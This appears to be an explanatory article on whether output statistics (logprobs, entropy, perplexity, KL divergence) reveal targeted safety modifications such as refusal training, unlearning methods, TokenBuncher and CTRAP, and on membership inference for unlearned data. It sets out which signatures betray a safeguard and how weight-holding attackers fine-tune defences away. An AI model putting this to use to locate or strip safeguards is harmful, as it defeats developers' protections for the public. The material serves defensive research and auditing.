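# Can attackers find and remove targeted safety modifications by examining a model's output statistics?

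## What output statistics are and who can see them

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A targeted safety modification is a change to the model, or to the service around it, that aims to alter behaviour on a chosen, narrow class of inputs (the protected inputs) and leave the rest alone. If the protected inputs are questions about making weapons, for instance, developers may train the model to refuse them, train it to lose the knowledge needed to answer them, or put a filter in front of it.

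A targeted safety modification can leave measurable traces, called output signatures. On protected inputs, a modified model may assign different probabilities to the possible next words than an unmodified one would, write in a recognisable style, or answer faster or slower. An attacker who could detect these signatures might learn that a safeguard exists, work out what it covers, and perhaps remove it. Auditors may want to use the same measurements to check that a safeguard is still in place. Attackers and auditors can measure more when they see more of the model's output.

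### From logits to probabilities

At each position in a text the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give it in its usual form, for token $i$ with logit $z_i$:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

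$T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, with logits of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these logits are about 4, 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Halving the temperature squares the exponentials, so the same logits give probabilities of roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to hold the temperature fixed or use log probabilities ("logprobs"), which Chauvin and colleagues define as the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1. A logprob of 0 means the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely.

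### Confidence, entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Confidence has no single agreed formula. The simplest is the probability of the most likely token, $\max_v p(v \mid c)$, where $c$ is the text so far. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for Google's developers, measures confidence by the logprob of the token the model chose and treats a small gap between the top two candidates as a sign of ambiguity.

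Entropy takes in the whole distribution. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, write it as a sum over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid c)\,\log p(v \mid c)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Low entropy means that a few tokens hold nearly all the probability.

Perplexity belongs to a particular text. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is

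$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

with natural logarithms, where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$, including the prompt. If a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.1, the perplexity is 5, the same as if the model had been choosing evenly among five tokens at each step. A text that the model finds predictable has a perplexity near 1.

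The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Developers also use it in training. In the reinforcement learning methods that Feng and colleagues describe, a KL penalty keeps the model being trained close to the version it started from, called the reference model.

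The table applies these measures to the four-token vocabulary. The first row shows the original model, and the other three show ways a modification might change it.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the original (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (original) | 0.40 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
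| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 0.66 |

In the second row, the model gives one token an unusually high probability. A defence could have this effect by training the model towards one stock reply, and the defence that Feng and colleagues propose deliberately lowers entropy on harmful queries. The even spread is the opposite case, with unusually high entropy. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that push the output towards this kind of uniform distribution. In the last row, the modification has reversed the ranking of the tokens, so D is now more probable than A, but confidence and entropy are unchanged. Only the KL divergence shows the change, and computing it requires the original distribution.

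Low entropy is not suspicious in itself, either. The reference documentation for OpenAI's API (an interface through which programs query a model) shows the logprobs of what looks like a real reply to a plain "Hello!". The first token, "Hello", has a probability of about 73%, against 27% for "Hi". The exclamation mark that follows has nearly 98%, and the word after that more than 99.9%. The second row of the table would look ordinary in the middle of a greeting. A signature is a departure from what is expected *on that input*, and the expectation has to come from a reference model or from the same model's behaviour on comparable prompts.

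Measurement noise complicates this further. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and got logprobs that varied around an average. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the numerical result. Another is that successive requests may go to different hardware. Detecting a small signature therefore requires enough repeated requests to average out the noise.

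### Three questions

Whether someone has modified a model, which inputs the modification covers, and whether anyone can undo it are separate questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered. Discussions of this subject tend to conflate them.

Chauvin and colleagues built a test that compares the logprobs of a single output token after a prompt about one token long. In their experiments, it could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), even though the prompt had nothing to do with the content of the change. That is the method's strength, but it also means that a positive result gives little information. The cause might be new safety training, a compressed copy of the model or a different set of graphics processors, and the researchers deliberately don't try to distinguish these. So even a very sensitive test of whether a model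 was modified may not help at all in identifying which inputs the modification affects.

Coverage is easy to establish for some defences and hard for others. Refusals are visible in the model's text, at least for prompts that somebody has tried. A model that has lost some knowledge may look as if it never learned the subject, and every model has many gaps of that kind.

Undoing a modification depends mostly on control over the model. A customer might know exactly which questions trigger a safeguard and still have no way to alter it. A clever prompt can get one answer past the safeguard, but the safeguard is still there for the next question. Someone who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can try to train the safeguard away without first locating it. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker with this access who expects the model to have protections, understands in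 general how they work, and goes straight to fine-tuning without trying to detect them.

### Unlearning

Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, whereas unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) sets out the standard terms. The forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the part of the training data whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the rest. Exact unlearning means training again from scratch on the retain set alone, which produces the retrained model. Approximate unlearning aims to bring the existing model close to the retrained one without retraining from scratch.

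Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, require that the unlearned and retrained models be identical or indistinguishable in distribution. This standard is mostly theoretical for large language models. Qiu and colleagues consider complete retraining generally infeasible at that scale, and outside auditors have no access to proprietary training data. In practice, researchers settle for a looser aim, that the model should no longer reproduce the forget set and should preserve the rest. This aim barely constrains the probabilities the model assigns to the forgotten material, so unlearning can leave signatures in them.

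The signature of unlearning also depends on which model is used for comparison. A perfectly unlearned model would show no signature compared with a model retrained without the forgotten data, but it would still differ from the original model on that data. Membership inference, here a statistical test of whether a given example was among the unlearned data, uses the unlearned model's differences from either the retrained model or the original.

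For safety purposes, the forget set also differs from the protected inputs, because it consists of training texts and the protected inputs are whatever users may type. Nobody has a complete list of the documents that contribute to a dangerous capability, so developers assemble a set of samples to stand in for it, a practice Qiu and colleagues describe for whole entities and capabilities. How far the effect spreads beyond those samples has to be measured.

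### Who sees what

The broadest division is between black-box access, which means seeing only a model's outputs, with or without probabilities, and white-box access, which means holding the weights. Authors draw the line in different places. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place access to probabilities in an intermediate "grey-box" level, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) criticizes some research for claiming to be black-box while assuming grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning through an API as grey-box, while Feng and colleagues describe a customer with that access as a black-box attacker. Because the labels vary, it is safer to state what a person can actually see.

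At the lowest level of access, users see only text. For example, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's service query Claude ignores requests for logprobs and always returns that field empty. Users can still estimate probabilities from text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this by requesting the same continuation many times and counting how often each token appears, then calculates entropy and perplexity from the counts. The method is slow and often misses rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in a hundred samples. Anthropic's recent models also fix a sampling setting so that the service draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability, so less likely tokens never appear in the text.

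Some services return log probabilities (logprobs) for the most likely tokens. OpenAI returns up to 20 per position, according to its documentation, and marks a chosen token outside the top 20 with a placeholder value of -9999. Dong reports the same maximum for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token.

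How much a short list of top tokens leaves out depends on the shape of the distribution. In OpenAI's greeting, "Hello" and "Hi" together hold 99.6% of the probability, so the entropy must be between about 0.88 and 0.95 bits, however the remaining 0.4% is spread over, say, 100,000 other tokens. If a defence had flattened the distribution across the whole vocabulary, the top 20 tokens would hold only a small share of the probability. An observer could not then calculate the exact entropy, but would easily notice how small that share was.

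It is less clear what customers get from reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's greeting comes from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off, but according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject that setting. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of the GPT-5 series quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support logprobs, but also reported getting them from several of those models with reasoning off. If the same restriction holds for GPT-6.2, its customers get only text. An ordinary API customer therefore gets text and sometimes the top few probabilities.

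Full logits give one score for every token in the vocabulary. Charnock and colleagues list them separately from logprobs among the kinds of access that a developer might grant to outside evaluators. Evaluators with full logits can calculate entropy and perplexity exactly because even the least likely tokens are included. Such access is uncommon. Most third-party evaluators can query a model and observe its outputs but cannot inspect its internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

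Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has all of this. They can run the model locally and read every logit on every prompt, with no rate limit and far more control over the noise that affects API measurements. They can also inspect the activations (the intermediate values inside the network), compute gradients, and retrain the model.

People at any of these access levels may have two versions of the same model. KL divergence requires such a pair, and it can detect the kind of change in the table's last row, which entropy misses. Liu and colleagues explain that a pair reveals more than either version alone because the outputs from before and after unlearning differ most informatively on the forgotten data, so comparing them can expose which data were forgotten. An API customer can compare two versions using responses saved before an update,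 since the two services that Chauvin and colleagues compare may be one service at two times. Anyone can compare versions of an open-weight model if the developer published both the original and the modified weights. Evaluators may get a pair by agreement, as the access methods in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy include checkpoints from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version that never went through harmlessness training.

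## How targeted defences change a model's probabilities

Training changes a model by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the behaviour its developers want. The loss used to train a targeted defence is the best guide to the signature the defence will leave, because it determines which inputs the training acts on and how the model should respond to them. Many of these losses only partly determine how the model's probabilities change. For example, a loss can lower the probability of a forbidden answer without specifying which other words gain that probability, so entropy may rise or fall.

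### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Minimising this loss lowers the log probability of every forget-set answer, with no floor. Confidence in the original answer falls, and the perplexity of the forgotten text rises.

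The effect on entropy depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose A is the token to forget in the invented four-token vocabulary, and its probability drops to zero while the other three keep their proportions. If the four probabilities start at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the remaining three become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.46 bits. If the model had memorised A, with a probability of 0.97 against 0.01 for each of the others, the remaining three become a third each, and entropy rises from 0.24 to 1.58 bits. Developers mostly want to remove things the model has learned well, so a rise seems the better guess, at least early in training.

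The spread of probability across other tokens may not last. The derivative of $\log p(A)$ with respect to the logit of another token $j$ is $-p_j$, so each step of gradient ascent on the loss raises the competing logits in proportion to their current probabilities, and the most probable competitor gains most. In a model this simple, long training would concentrate the probability again, on a wrong token. A real network shares its weights across all tokens and prompts, so the algebra is only suggestive. It is consistent, though, with an observation that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, that models unlearned by gradient ascent tend to produce repeated words or gibberish, with unusually little variety.

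Gradient ascent also keeps pushing down the probability of an answer A after A has become improbable. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model fits the data. Under ascent, the derivative with respect to A's own logit is $1 - p(A)$, which is close to 1 when A is improbable, so training continues to lower that logit at nearly full strength. Because the model uses the same weights for other inputs, these updates damage its answers to those too. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the reversed gradient disrupts unrelated knowledge, and that some researchers therefore restrict ascent to the parameters most closely tied to the target.

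Another remedy is to add the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This combination is gradient difference, which Zhang and colleagues label GA+RT. They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark built on invented biographies. They first trained a Llama-2-7B-chat model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They measured success by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Measuring forget quality is therefore a small detection experiment, but it requires access to the retrained model.

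Gradient ascent mostly failed this test. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent and gradient difference both reached their best forget quality at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. At 5% and 10%, neither method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With gradient ascent alone, KL divergence from the original model grew quickly, general performance fell to zero and the answers became gibberish. Developers who use these methods usually have to stop training early, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to stop. The same loss can therefore leave a faint or an obvious statistical signature, depending on when training stops.

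### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the replacement that Zhang and colleagues propose. It comes from direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. NPO treats each forget-set answer as the rejected half of a pair and drops the preferred half:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

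Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets, and the loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient points the same way as that of gradient ascent, but each example carries a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $W$ is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.18 when an answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still 0.89 at a tenth, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically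 under NPO.

Even with logarithmic growth, NPO can degrade text well beyond the forgotten facts. One reason is that the loss applies to whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so in a sentence about where an author was born, the loss penalises the ordinary words "was born in" as well as the name of the town. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

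Adding the retain loss helps, and it does so in an unexpected way. In the test that removed 10% of the authors, raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as general performance, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves answer templates and grammar while the NPO term removes particular facts. That would make sense of the result, because a retrained model that has never heard of an author still writes fluent sentences about them. A model that has lost its fluency is easier to tell from the retrained one. (Raising the weight further, from 2 to 5, lowered forget quality again, perhaps because it drowned out the NPO term.)

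With the retain loss, NPO produced fluent answers that followed the familiar templates but contained wrong facts. It was the only method tested that passed the forget-quality test for forgetting 10% of the training data while largely preserving general performance, and with retuned weights it also passed at 50% and 90%. KL divergence from the original model on the forget set settled at a moderate level, whereas under gradient ascent it grew very large. Zhang and colleagues report KL divergence and the variety of the text, but not entropy. Entropy would probably rise where the model used to give a memorised name, since many names would now fit, and change little on the surrounding words, but this is a guess.

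### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) doesn't mention output probabilities in its loss at all. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It works on activations. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the loss as

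$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at a chosen layer of the model in training, $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ is the corresponding vector in the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. The first term moves the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector $\mathbf{u}$, scaled by $c$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model.

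According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU's random target is predetermined, so RMU pulls the activations of every hazardous token towards the same point. The target $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 whose elements come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Barez and colleagues report that Li and colleagues apply this target after the eighth layer. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) locates the perturbation within a small window of the network's MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately.

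This is why the answers are incoherent. The later layers learned to predict the next word from activations that carry information about the text so far. After RMU, the activations for hazardous tokens all look much the same and unlike those from ordinary training, so they retain little information about the question. The output therefore looks like a malfunction rather than a refusal. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords and close to a step function: once the model detects a hazardous concept, the distortion continues through all the later tokens of the prompt.

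The loss does not determine whether the model becomes less confident. Activations with no useful content might lead to a flat distribution over many tokens. But a nearly constant input to the later layers could equally produce a nearly constant output, such as one token repeated with high confidence.

Barez and colleagues cite a finding that RMU may fail when the original activation vector is longer than the random one. A variant called Adaptive RMU avoids this by scaling the target to the length of the original activations. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that a significant part of RMU's effect comes from noise the model injects when it detects a hazardous context, rather than from removing the knowledge. If that is right, the same noise largely produces both the protection and the signature, so a developer could not easily remove the signature without weakening the protection.

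There is some direct evidence that such methods change the probability of harmful text. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied NPO to one Llama-2-7B model and RepNoise to another. RepNoise, a relative of RMU, pushes the activations on harmful text towards Gaussian noise. At the start of later fine-tuning, both models had a higher loss per token on harmful text, and therefore a higher perplexity, than a model without these defences. This signature also appeared on test examples outside the fine-tuning data.

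A targeted defence can also affect a model's performance outside the protected topic. When Feng and colleagues applied RepNoise to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.4% to 77.0%.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the loss determines where the probability goes. Developers pair each sensitive question $x$ with a refusal $\tilde{y}$, and training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$, the ordinary loss with the refusal substituted for the original answer. If most refusals in the training data open in the same few ways, the model will put most of its probability on those openings. Its confidence in the first words of a response to such questions should then rise, and the entropy should fall.

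In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined first-token distributions to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get a harmful answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. They found that for benign prompts, the model usually had one or two likely first tokens and gave all the others very small probabilities. Successful attacks produced more plausible first tokens, so the entropy was higher. In a single worked example, the first-token logits for a request for bomb-making instructions shifted downwards after the attack.

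The benign prompts, which the model answers normally, already had low first-token entropy, so a low value on a protected prompt would not stand out. The first token itself is probably more informative than the model's confidence in it. The prompts with higher entropy had been altered to defeat the refusal, so their entropy does not show how refusal training affects the model's output on an ordinary question.

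It is even less certain how far into the answer the change extends. Candogan and colleagues gave their detector the 50 highest logits at each of the first five positions, reasoning that the prompt affects the distribution most strongly early in the answer. They chose five by testing what worked for the detector, so the number doesn't measure how deep refusal training goes. Feng and colleagues, summarising earlier work by other researchers, call current alignment "often shallow" and say it constrains only the initial tokens, but they don't say how many. Measuring the depth would require giving the same prompt and partial answer to versions of a model from before and after refusal training, then computing the KL divergence between their output distributions at each position.

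Models can also refuse inputs that nobody meant to protect. Zhang and colleagues tested alternatives to NPO, including training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the authors it was meant to forget. Models trained this way tended to profess ignorance on commonsense questions too. Their probability is then concentrated on the opening words of that reply even for harmless questions, so anyone can observe the effect.

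### TokenBuncher

Feng and colleagues propose TokenBuncher, a defence that deliberately lowers entropy. It is meant to stop attackers who use reinforcement learning to make a model helpful with harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. If all the answers are the same, they get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce.

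Feng and colleagues turn this into a bound on the attacker's gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)}$$

$J$ is what the attacker tries to maximise, $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's answers and $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the model is still close to its starting point. The key quantity is $1 - \sum_v p(v)^2$, the average squared size of the push that a sampled answer gives to the logits, up to a small allowance for how the rewards are scaled. For a single token sampled from four options with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.70. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.06. The gradient approaches zero as entropy does, whatever rewards the scoring program gives.

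Lowering entropy directly on a fixed set of harmful questions was not enough. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this simple version reduced the harmful score (the share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe) to zero on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. But after reinforcement-learning attacks, the score rose to between 31.5% and 50%, compared with about 46% to 48% for the unprotected model. Feng and colleagues traced the failure to harmful questions missing from the defender's data. The low entropy had not spread to the whole class of protected inputs, so the model could still give harmful answers to these questions for the attacker to reward.

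TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning itself. On harmful questions, the reward rises as the average entropy across the answer's tokens falls. On harmless questions, a penalty based on KL divergence discourages drift from the original model. The model trains on answers it samples during training, which are more varied than a fixed data set, so the low entropy generalises better.

Even when the favoured token has a probability near 1, the other tokens keep their old pattern at a much smaller scale, and an attacker can restore that pattern by lowering the favoured token's probability. A second component, the Token Noiser, therefore trains the model towards random weights on all the other tokens, so that raising them produces gibberish. After a reinforcement-learning attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version without noise scored 46.67% on a set of hazardous questions, and the version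 with noise scored 7.96%.

The noise raises entropy, which the reward is meant to lower, by moving probability from the favoured token to thousands of unlikely ones. Feng and colleagues use the reward alone for the first eighth of training and then alternate between the reward and the noise. Entropy on harmful questions should still be low after training, but how low needs to be measured.

The main tests covered three models (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct) and four reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++). Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher cut harmful scores by 51.3% on average, compared with 5.9% for the rival defences they tested. After an attack, the unprotected models gave unsafe answers to between 43% and 86% of the harmful test questions, while the protected models did so for at most 2%. On benign tests of mathematics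 and general knowledge, the protected models scored within three points of the originals, sometimes above them. The results were weaker for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose protected version gave unsafe answers about 12% of the time both before and after an attack.

Feng and colleagues plotted the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on creative prompts with and without TokenBuncher, to check that the defence had not made the model less creative. The two distributions were close, so an observer who measured entropy only on creative prompts would probably not notice the defence.

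They did not publish the matching comparison for harmful prompts, so the size of the entropy gap on those prompts and how easily someone could see it are unknown. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is also not a neutral baseline, because it gave unsafe answers to under 8% of the HarmBench requests and may well already have had peaked distributions on many of them.

In the paper's sample answers to four different harmful questions, the original model's refusals mostly referred to the topic at hand. The protected model apologised, said it could not assist, and invited other questions, in almost the same words every time. Someone who could see only the text might notice this repetition and suspect a defence. But four chosen examples can't show how often that suspicion would be right, and many ordinary models also have a stock refusal.

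### CTRAP

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", aims for no visible change at all until somebody starts harmful fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues begin with a collapse loss, $\ell_C$, which is low when the model predicts one fixed, meaningless token whatever the context. They then train the model to minimise

$$\ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{align}}) + \lambda\,\ell_C\big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{harm}})\big)$$

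The first term is ordinary safety training on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. The bracketed expression in the second term is the set of weights the model would have after one small step of training on harmful data. CTRAP uses the second term to train for collapse at those weights, and the first to train for good behaviour at the current ones. If an attacker keeps training the model in the harmful direction, it should end up repeating the fixed token on every input, with confidence near 1 and entropy near 0.

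Yi and colleagues report that the trap stays dormant during benign fine-tuning, when the collapse loss hardly changes, and that this loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning. The rise is odd because, by their own definition, a model that has collapsed onto the fixed token has a low collapse loss, so the loss should fall. The description may have the sign reversed, or the plot may show some other quantity.

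Dormancy during benign fine-tuning is also not the same as invisibility before it. To a first approximation, with $g$ for the gradient on harmful data,

$$\ell_C(\theta - \alpha g) \approx \ell_C(\theta) - \alpha\, g \cdot \nabla_\theta\,\ell_C(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the current model's collapse loss. Training can lower the total either by preparing a later collapse, as intended, or by making the model slightly more prone to collapse now. Only the ordinary safety training counteracts the second effect.

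Feng and colleagues' results for CTRAP, which they used as a point of comparison, are consistent with this. Before any attack, CTRAP lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 89.4% to 60.2%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 56.8% to 27.6%. They were testing a competitor to their own method, with its default settings and on a newer model than the Qwen2-7B used in the original experiments, so careful tuning might well reduce these losses. But anyone who gave the original and modified models the same mathematics problems would notice a drop of 29 points without looking at any probabilities.

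The table sets out the direction of change that each method's loss implies, with the measured exceptions.

| Method | Direction of change on the inputs it targets | Where the change sits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Probability of the forgotten text falls without limit; entropy can rise or fall | Whole answers in the forget set, spreading to other text as training continues |
| Gradient difference | As for gradient ascent, with a counterweight on retained text | As for gradient ascent; the collapse still occurred on TOFU |
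| NPO | Probability of the forgotten text falls, ever more slowly; the loss leaves entropy open | Whole answers, including ordinary words; mostly the facts when a retain loss is added |
| RMU | Activations move towards one fixed vector and text becomes incoherent; the loss leaves entropy open | Activations in a few layers, from the first recognised hazardous concept onwards |
| Refusal training | Confidence in stock openings rises and entropy falls | Reportedly the opening tokens; depth not established here by measurement |
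| TokenBuncher | Entropy falls, by an unpublished amount | Every position of the answer, plus noise among the unlikely tokens |
| CTRAP | By design none until harmful fine-tuning, then near-certainty in one token; benign scores fell earlier in one comparison | The way the weights respond to further training |

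## Testing whether a particular example was unlearned

Unlearning lowers the probability a model assigns to the forgotten text, so someone who has a particular text can check whether the model assigns it a lower probability than expected. This is a form of membership inference, which ordinarily tests whether an example was in the training data and relies on models being more confident about examples they trained on.

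Ordinary membership inference mostly fails on large language models, which train on trillions of words and typically train on each text only once. Mou, Deepak and colleagues argue in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (FUMA, 2025) that unlearning restores the conditions in which these tests work. The developer runs many training steps on very few examples, which can leave a detectable trace.

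### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the unlearning version as a game. A researcher trains a model, makes it unlearn a forget set, and then flips a coin to decide whether to give a tester an example from the forget set or one the model never saw. The tester also receives the unlearned model and has to work out whether the example is a "member", which now means that it was in the forget set.

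The tester must decide whether the model trained on the example and then unlearned it, or never saw it. The true positive rate is the share of unlearned examples that the tester flags as unlearned, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen examples that the tester flags as unlearned. Loosening the threshold for flagging an example raises both rates.

Suppose, hypothetically, that models that never saw a text give it an average log probability of −3 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across models. Models that trained on the text and then unlearned it average −5, with the same standard deviation. If both sets of values are normally distributed and the tester flags models whose average is below −4, the true positive rate is 97.7% and the false positive rate is 2.3%.

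Researchers often combine the results for all thresholds into one number, the AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unlearned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one that wasn't unlearned. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

For a score $s$, the best possible rule uses the likelihood ratio:

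$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{trained on, then unlearned})}{p(s \mid \text{never seen})}$$

Flagging examples with a high ratio gives the highest true positive rate for any given false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In the invented case, the ratio is 1 at a score of −4 and about 55 at −4.5. If unlearning were perfect, the two distributions would be identical, the ratio would be 1 everywhere, and no rule could do better than guessing.

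The two distributions are hard to know, so testers usually estimate them by training shadow models, which are stand-ins trained with and without the example. For a large language model, this can cost more than most testers can afford.

### The Streisand effect

In the invented case, the tester succeeds because the developer lowered the average too much. If unlearning had stopped at an average of −3.2, the best threshold would catch 58% of the unlearned examples and wrongly flag 42% of the others, which is barely better than guessing. If it had stopped much earlier, at −1, the tester could separate the two groups as well as at −5 by looking for unusually *high* values.

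An unlearned example is hardest to detect when the model assigns it about the same probability as a model that was never trained on it would. Forgetting beyond that point makes the example stand out again. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, a general name for attempts to suppress information that end up drawing attention to it.

Hayes and colleagues observed this in PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned the model until it had memorised 100 random strings, then tried to make it forget them by training it further on the retained data. The test was least accurate at identifying the strings after two passes through that data. Its accuracy then rose, and by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before any unlearning.

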